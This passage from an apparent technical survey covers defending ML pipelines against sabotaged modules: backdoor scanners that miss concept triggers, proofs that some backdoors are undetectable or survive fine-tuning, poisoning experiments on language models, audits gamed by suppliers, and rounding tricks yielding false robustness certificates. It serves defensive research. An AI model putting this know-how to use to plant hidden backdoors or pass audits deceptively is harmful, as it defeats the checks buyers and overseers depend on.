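Newer attacks have exposed more serious gaps. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) uses an ordinary visual concept, such as a clock or a mirror, as the trigger. DECREE detected none of ten CLIP encoders backdoored this way, and another scanner, SSL-Cleanse, detected one. The test covered only one type of attack, but it shows that a clean scan is weak evidence that an encoder has no backdoor when the trigger isn't a small fixed pattern.

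Some later methods look for suspicious pictures instead of suspicious encoders. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) searches the training data for poisoned examples. With a ResNet-50 encoder and a threshold that catches 95% of them, its best methods wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean examples for all but two types of attack. This helps a company that is training its own encoder, but the buyer of a finished one rarely has the training data. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) needs only the suspect encoder and each incoming picture, so it can protect a system already in use.

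None of these methods tests for contamination in general. The amplifying network has no fixed trigger, because the attacker computes a new perturbation for each image. A fragile encoder that was built in good faith has no planted behaviour.

### Weaknesses that no efficient test can find

Scanners may improve, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a malicious trainer can plant some weaknesses that no efficient test will find. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Anyone who holds a secret key can then make the model give a wrong answer by slightly changing any input. The results depend on what the tester can see.

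| Tester's access | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Can only submit inputs and read the outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions exist: some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Also has all the weights and the training data | Certain networks with one hidden layer and random features | Some problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
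| Also has all the weights and the training data | Certain one-layer networks with a different activation function | It is hard to find a fully connected group hidden in a random network |

Cryptographers widely believe the first two assumptions, and newer encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers are based on lattice problems. In the first case, an efficient tester without the key can't find even one input on which the original and the backdoored classifier differ, though someone who reads the weights might still notice that something has been added. In the other two cases, such a tester can't tell the backdoored network from one without a backdoor, even by reading the weights.

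The theorem also limits robustness guarantees. If an efficient procedure never approves a network from this family that has such a weakness, it must also reject nearly all the honest networks that look the same. Otherwise, it would serve as the test that the theorem rules out.

Fine-tuning doesn't reliably remove backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent never changes its weights. They apply this method to the backdoors hidden from testers who can only submit inputs, and leave open whether backdoors hidden in the weights can also survive fine-tuning.

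These proofs concern classifiers. The argument about testers who can't see the weights doesn't depend on what the model computes, so it should also apply to a module that outputs a picture or a list of features. Some planted weaknesses can still be detected. The steganogram decoder, for example, is easy to recognise from its singular values.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the result to deep networks and to testers with unlimited computing power. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, no test can beat guessing by more than roughly √(m/n), ignoring slowly growing factors. The extension requires the first layer to be a fixed random matrix, the later layers to neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs to be whole numbers.

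This backdoor does the opposite of a contamination attack. It makes two clearly different inputs produce almost the same output, and small changes can't have large effects after the first layer. It still matters for modules, because no downstream system can reliably tell two inputs apart if it receives nearly identical features for both.

Bogdanov and colleagues also describe a flaw in the 2022 lattice-based construction, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. A buyer's adversarial search could therefore show that such a network is weak, but it would find an honest network of the same kind just as weak.

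Whether an audit can find a backdoor also depends on how it was planted. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. For the backdoor to work, the model has to learn in training the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too, so the attacker can't install a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

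Experiments on four language models were consistent with this. When the rule was easy to learn, both the attack and its reconstruction succeeded, and when it was as hard as a cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance. But the defender needs examples of triggers, which are usually available only after an attack or extensive testing. The result also doesn't cover a saboteur who edits the weights directly, as in tilting.

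### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to neutralise a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for addition gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. Because u is random, the program is unlikely to make a mistake in any of these additions, and the majority answer over many repetitions is almost certainly right.

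For a model that predicts a number, the method assumes that the true values lie close to a linear function. To get a prediction for a suspicious input x, the user questions the model at two random points on a line through x and extends the line back to x. If the answers at distances 2 and 3 are 14 and 16, the prediction at x is 10. An attacker who has corrupted the answers around x gains nothing, because the user never asks there. (Randomized smoothing does ask near x, so it fails if the whole neighbourhood is corrupt.)

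Extending the line magnifies errors. If the two answers were 14.1 and 15.9, the prediction would be 10.5, so errors of 0.1 in the answers would become an error of 0.5 in the prediction. In the basic method, errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of input dimensions. The user repeats the procedure and takes the median, which requires no labelled data.

Goldwasser and colleagues also cover polynomials and certain functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. The guarantees hold even for an untrusted model, as long as its average accuracy is good, which the user can check. They also require the true answers to have a known, simple form, and nobody knows such a form for the labels of photographs.

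The decoder shows how much the guarantees depend on the data. Because it is linear, estimating its output by extending a line through two of its other outputs gives the same result as running it directly, including the hidden truck. The guarantee for linear functions requires good accuracy on inputs spread evenly over a region of the space, but the decoder behaves like the identity only on natural images. A buyer who knows which linear function a module should compute would do better to write that function independently.

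### Signatures and provenance records

A digital signature lets a buyer check who released a module and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher computes the signature from the file with a secret key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. If a criminal replaces the encoder on a download site with an altered copy, the signature no longer matches. But if the criminal publishes the altered encoder under a new name and signs it, the signature is valid. A valid signature on the HGD filter would not stop it from weakening a robust classifier.

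Provenance records cover a module's history, including its source code, training data and the software that built it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) warns that a compromised build system can reinsert a backdoor into a clean model. Reproducible builds can help because someone else can repeat the build and check that it produces the same file.

Even a complete record of code and data may not reveal a backdoor. In the 2022 constructions that hide one in the weights, the malicious trainer runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the buyer could supply those numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together. The trainer would also have to prove that it did the computation correctly, which takes considerably more work than the training itself. These measures could help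 a customer who only rents computing power, but not one who relies on the supplier to design the training.

### Certifying a secret model

Some suppliers want to prove that a model is good without revealing it. Cryptographic certification uses two tools for this. A commitment binds the supplier to one model, so the supplier can't switch models after the audit. A zero-knowledge proof shows that this model passed a stated test, such as a minimum accuracy on the auditor's data, without revealing anything else about it.

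*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can pass an audit and still behave badly afterwards. If the supplier sees the audit data before committing to a model, it can construct training data that makes the model perform well on the audit and badly elsewhere. In one experiment, the model's accuracy was over 99% on the audit data and below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. The proofs remained valid because the model had passed the audit, and simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data found nothing suspicious.

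The researchers examined nine published schemes and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. For three of those six, the published descriptions lack the detail for a firm verdict, but they suggest using public datasets, which would make the schemes vulnerable. Luck and colleagues propose testing on data independent of both the model and its training data. The supplier should commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh data. An auditor can't safely reuse a test set once the supplier has learned much of it.

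This remedy fixes an audit of properties such as accuracy, fairness and privacy on ordinary data. But the amplifying network by Hu and colleagues could pass an accuracy audit on fresh data without cheating. An auditor could instead ask for a proof of accuracy on attacked inputs, but the proof would cover only the attacks the auditor had tried.

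## Certificates that survive composition

An audit that finds no weakness may have missed one. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change up to a stated size alters the answer, so it also covers attacks that nobody has thought of. But a certificate for the downstream system covers changes to the module's output, G(x), whereas the attacker changes the input, x. A guarantee for the whole pipeline therefore requires knowing how much the module can enlarge a change to x.

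### The r/L bound

A module's Lipschitz constant L is the smallest number for which

‖G(x + δ) − G(x)‖ ≤ L ‖δ‖

holds for all x and δ. Suppose that F gives the same answer everywhere within a distance r of G(x). If δ is no longer than r/L, the module's output moves by at most L × r/L = r, so the answer stays the same. The composed system therefore has a certificate of radius r/L at x.

If r = 0.5, a module with L = 1 leaves the radius at 0.5. The steganogram decoder that Tanay and colleagues built with k = 450 has an L of about 450, which reduces the radius to about 0.0011. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, changing a single value by one grey level is a change of 0.0039, so this certificate doesn't cover any other picture that an ordinary image file can store.

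A tiny radius doesn't prove that an attack exists. For example, the earlier toy module, which computes (x₁, 100x₂), could feed a classifier that uses only the first number. The module's L is 100, so the bound cuts the radius at (1, 0) from 1 to 0.01. But the true radius is still 1, because the classifier doesn't use the number that the module stretches.

The buyer also has to compute r at G(x), the picture that F receives. A certificate of radius r for F at x covers G(x) only if the module moves the picture by a distance d smaller than r, which leaves a radius of r − d around G(x). If the module outputs features or a smaller picture, F can't take x as input.

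Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how to get r from a classifier's scores when the classifier has a known constant L_F. For the ℓ2 norm,

r = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 L_F)

If the two scores are 0.9 and 0.2 and L_F is 1, r is about 0.5. Computing r takes only one run of the classifier. Brau and colleagues note that a certificate guarantees a stable answer, which may still be wrong. When a prepared steganogram decodes to a clear truck, F may well label it "truck" with a large certified radius, so the user has to rely on the certificate computed at the unaltered cat image for protection.

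Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of several parts gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole, as long as all the constants use the same norm. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) includes a short proof for a composition F∘G. Norms are easy to mix up. For example, changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255, the usual ℓ∞ budget, is an ℓ2 change of about 1.74, far outside an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

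A certificate can also be valid but too small to cover an attack. The nearest-neighbour resizer has an L of 1 in the ℓ2 norm, so F keeps its full certified radius when placed behind it, but the attack with the hidden wolf makes a much larger change. If the attacker alters 65,536 pixels by a fifth of the brightness range in all three colours, the ℓ2 change is about 89, far beyond a certified radius of 0.5.

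The file-type classifier in Gmail needs a different rule, because it outputs a label and the scanner receives the file itself. The radius for the whole system is the smaller of the classifier's radius and the selected scanner's, with no multiplication. If the label stays the same for up to 20 changed bytes and the selected scanner's verdict stays the same for up to 8, the system's verdict stays the same for up to 8.

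### Finding an upper limit on L

For a linear module, L in the ℓ2 norm is the largest singular value, which a computer can find easily. For a deep network, L is the largest stretch anywhere in the input space. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that computing L exactly is NP-hard even for networks with two layers, so a fast method that worked for all of them would also solve a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. With three layers, even estimating L to within a fixed factor is NP-hard.

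A certificate needs only an upper bound on L, however, and the product of the layers' constants provides one, though usually a loose one. For one CIFAR-10 network, *Lipschitz Bound Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) reports a product of 727, while the largest stretch measured on actual pictures was 19.28. The true constant lies between the two. If this network were placed in front of a classifier with r = 0.5, the product would certify a radius of 0.0007, and even the exact value of L would certify at most 0.026.

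*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes tighter methods that treat all the layers together as one optimisation problem. These methods need too much computation for the deep, wide networks that people use in practice.

Underestimating a layer's largest singular value is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate produces false certificates. Brau and colleagues warn about the power method, a popular way to estimate this value, because it approaches the true value from below, so stopping early inflates the certified radius. Gram iteration approaches the true value from above and is safe to stop at any time.

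Some modules have no finite L. Attention, the core operation in transformers, multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its stretch grows without limit as the input grows. Restricting pixel values to a fixed range makes the stretch finite, but it may still be enormous. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, which is a serious limitation because many current encoders are transformers.

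### Networks built to have L = 1

Developers can avoid the problem by building a network whose constant they know in advance. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Most designs use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, and activation functions that never increase the distance between two inputs. Training then has to push the highest score well above the others, because knowing L is of little use if r is close to zero.

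Such networks used to be small and inaccurate. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them up to two billion parameters, partly by using updates that keep the matrices orthogonal during training. The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a design from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025). Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and certifies at the stated ℓ2 radius.

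| Network and dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 with generated training pictures | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt, ImageNet, trained for a larger radius | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The loss of clean accuracy is now small on CIFAR-10, where a good ordinary classifier reaches about 95%, but it is still large on ImageNet. An ordinary classifier used in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reaches 88.6%, over 30 points more than LipNeXt at the smaller radius. The two classifiers differ in training as well as design, so the constraint on L may not explain the whole gap.

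The radii are also small. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.14 allows every pixel value to change at once by about two thirds of a grey level. BRONet's accuracy fell to 21.0% under an ℓ∞ attack of 8/255, so an adversarially trained classifier without a certificate may well be the better choice against that attack.

A module with L = 1 can't amplify differences between inputs, which rules out the steganogram decoder and anything like it. But some legitimate modules have to amplify them. One that makes dark photographs four times as bright has an L of at least 4, and a filter that maps similar attacked inputs back to different originals must widen the gap between them. A low L also doesn't make a module good. One that returns the same grey square for every picture has an L of 0 and perfect certificates, but it would immediately fail an accuracy test, so a buyer needs to check both L and accuracy.

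### Certificates and rounding errors

The bound assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether this matters by attacking a formally verified certifier, one whose code comes with a mathematical proof of correctness. For ordinary networks at the usual radii, the attack found no test image with a false certificate.

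Murray then altered an MNIST network as a malicious supplier might. The altered network adds a million to every value in its last hidden layer, and the next layer subtracts the effect. Mathematically, the two changes cancel and L stays the same, but on a computer the huge numbers cause rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. The network's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of the approved pictures, Murray found another picture within that radius that the network classified differently. After a similar change to a CIFAR-10 network, 370 certificates (7.9%) were false.

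The same trick should work in a module, though Murray tested only complete classifiers. A buyer can allow for it. If rounding moves the module's output by at most e for any input, two outputs can drift apart by an extra 2e, and the safe radius shrinks from r/L to

(r − 2e) / L

Murray's own certifier likewise computes L as usual and adds a separate limit on rounding. It rejected every certificate that the search had shown to be false, and for most of the networks it reduced certified accuracy only slightly.

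### Encoders with a linear head

The r/L bound uses the worst stretch over all inputs, although a user may care only about pictures like their own. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) derived a more local condition for an encoder G with a linear head. The head has a list of weights W_j for each class j and predicts the class with the highest score.

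When an attack moves the features by Δ, the lead of the winning class y over class j changes by (W_y − W_j)·Δ. This can't exceed ‖W_y − W_j‖ ‖Δ‖. The answer therefore stays the same if, for every other class j,

‖G(x + δ) − G(x)‖ ≤ (score of y − score of j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖

The smallest value on the right is the head's r. The left side is how far the attack moves this picture's features, so no global L is needed. A related theorem bounds how much an attack can raise the average loss in terms of the average movement of the features and the size of the head's weights. Anyone can measure that movement on unlabelled pictures before choosing a task.

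Both results require a linear head, and the measurement applies only while the encoder stays frozen. The loss theorem also requires a loss function that doesn't change too abruptly, which is true of the usual ones.

Nern and colleagues tested the condition on two adversarially trained encoders from RobustBench. Intel Image is a set of scene photographs.

| Encoder's training data | Task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Pictures that meet the condition |
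|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

Every picture that met the condition withstood the attack, but many that didn't meet it did too, so the condition is safe but conservative. The loss theorem was even more conservative, with its limit on the increase in loss 12 to 55 times the increase the attacks caused.

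Nern and colleagues attacked the encoder to measure how far the features moved, and a stronger attack might have moved them further, so the last column isn't a count of certificates. A certificate needs a proven upper limit on that movement, which would probably leave fewer pictures.

The ImageNet encoder's results suggest that buyers can't assume a "robust" encoder will stay robust on other data. Attacks moved its features by an average of 1.27 on ImageNet but 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST pictures enlarged to fit, where no robustness was left. Full fine-tuning was also unpredictable. It cut the CIFAR-100 encoder's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 42.2% to 3.9%, but raised the ImageNet encoder's from about 16% to 38.4%.

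### Replacing an encoder with a robust one

Several groups have found that replacing a fragile module with a robust one strengthens the whole system. They worked with CLIP, which many vision-language models use to process pictures.

*Robust CLIP* (2024) fine-tunes the encoder on adversarial images while keeping its features close to the original ones. Because the language model still receives nearly the same features it was trained on, developers can swap in the new encoder without retraining anything else. This makes the vision-language model more robust without changing F, which is the reverse of a contamination attack.

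Hossain and Imteaj (2024) report in *Sim-CLIP* that their encoder makes several vision-language models more robust to both targeted and untargeted attacks than earlier robust versions of CLIP do. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) trains CLIP on adversarial images from the start, and LLaVA, an open vision-language model, is more robust when it uses this encoder. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) made CLIP's text encoder more robust too, which improved image generation and retrieval under attack.

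None of this evidence is a certificate, because it comes from attacks the researchers chose. Robust CLIP also did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases when *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on natural variation in pictures, without norm-limited perturbations. A developer who expects unusual photographs more often than attacks might reasonably keep the ordinary encoder.

### Smoothing the whole pipeline

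Randomized smoothing gives a certificate even when L is unknown. The operator makes many copies of the input, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs them through the complete pipeline and takes the most common answer. The certificate applies to this vote, not to a single run of F∘G.

If p_A is the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up, the vote can't change within an ℓ2 radius of

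(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. If there are two classes, σ = 0.5 and the winning class gets 97.7% of the vote, the radius is about 0.5 × 2 = 1.

This works because the distributions of noisy copies of x and x + δ largely overlap when δ is short compared with σ. The pipeline receives almost the same mixture of pictures in both cases, so its votes can't differ much, however erratic it is. Brau and colleagues state this as a Lipschitz bound. For any underlying model, the probability of each answer, after conversion by Φ⁻¹, changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance.

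Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the operator estimates it from a sample. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 noisy copies per picture and accepts a 0.1% risk of error. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the radius can't exceed about 3.2σ. If the vote is too close to establish a winner, the system abstains. A pipeline that takes a hundredth of a second per copy would need about 100 seconds to certify one picture.

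Most classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so in 2020 Salman and colleagues proposed putting a denoiser between the noise and an existing classifier. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues used a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the resulting pipeline, in which the denoised picture goes to a pretrained encoder and then to a head for the user's task. The steps resemble those of DiffPure, a purifier without a certificate, but this pipeline gets its certificate from a vote over many noisy copies.

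The denoiser can itself do harm. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that diffusion models misestimate the amount of noise in an image and pass the classifier images that differ slightly from its training data. This made the smoothed system less accurate, but its certificates remained valid. Training the classifier to handle the denoiser's errors raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

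### Smoothing with a sabotaged module

The theorem makes no assumptions about the quality of the pipeline, so it should also hold when G is malicious, although this is inferred from the mathematics and hasn't been tested as a defence. Trusted code has to add the noise before the input reaches G. G can then corrupt the votes, which lowers accuracy or makes the system abstain, but it can't raise the risk of a false certificate above the agreed limit. The operator doesn't have to find the sabotage, which matters because some backdoors are provably undetectable.

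The steganogram decoder with one tilted direction is a good test case. Suppose the answer changes from "cat" to "truck" once the main component falls by 9, and nothing else affects it. The attacker then needs an input change of 9/450 = 0.02. Noise with σ = 0.01 shifts the main component by about 4.5, so "cat" gets 97.7% of the votes and the certified radius is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, exactly the size of change the attacker needs. With σ = 0.5, the noise shifts the component by about 225, "cat" gets only about 52% of the votes, and the system is close to abstaining. An operator who expected a radius near 1 would notice that something was wrong.

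Several things would void the guarantee:

- The module keeps state between queries. It could recognise a run of noisy copies of one picture, behave well while the operator certifies it, and misbehave afterwards. The theorem needs the same function on every call. (Randomness inside the module is harmless if it is fresh and independent each time.)
- The module can predict the noise or obtain the clean input some other way, for example because its supplier also wrote the random number generator. It could then subtract the noise and act on x directly.
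- The operator adds the noise after G. The vote then gives a radius around G(x), and the r/L bound applies again.

Running each copy in a freshly started process without network access would prevent most forms of memory. Even then, the certificate covers only changes within its radius. A module that gets a class of ordinary pictures wrong, like the one that turned warplanes into tractor trailers, can receive valid certificates for its wrong answers.

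### Certifying the parts or the assembled system

Separate certificates suit a market in which different companies make the parts. A supplier can publish L once, and each customer can combine it with the r of their own classifier. The resulting bound can be loose, because L doesn't account for which directions affect F's output. For the harmless toy module that computes (x₁, 100x₂), separate certificates give a radius of 0.01 at the point (1, 0). Smoothing the assembled system with σ = 0.5 gives the true radius of 1, minus a small loss due to sampling.

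A certificate for the assembled system is specific to that system. The table lists the work that remains when somebody changes a part.

| What changes | Separate certificates | Smoothed pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| The module | Bound the new L and recompute r at every new G(x) | Repeat the votes |
| The downstream system | Recompute r at every G(x); L stands | Repeat the votes |
| The number format or hardware | Recheck the rounding limits of both parts | Repeat the votes |
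| The code that adds noise | Nothing | Check the code and repeat the votes |

Replacing the module invalidates r even if the new one has the same L, because F now receives different pictures. Fine-tuning an encoder counts as replacing it, and so does compressing it to 16-bit numbers. Murray found false certificates at radii between about 0.0004 and 0.009 at 16 bits, compared with 0.000002 or less at 32 bits. An operator whose supplier updates modules automatically should therefore hold back each update until somebody has redone the relevant row of the table.
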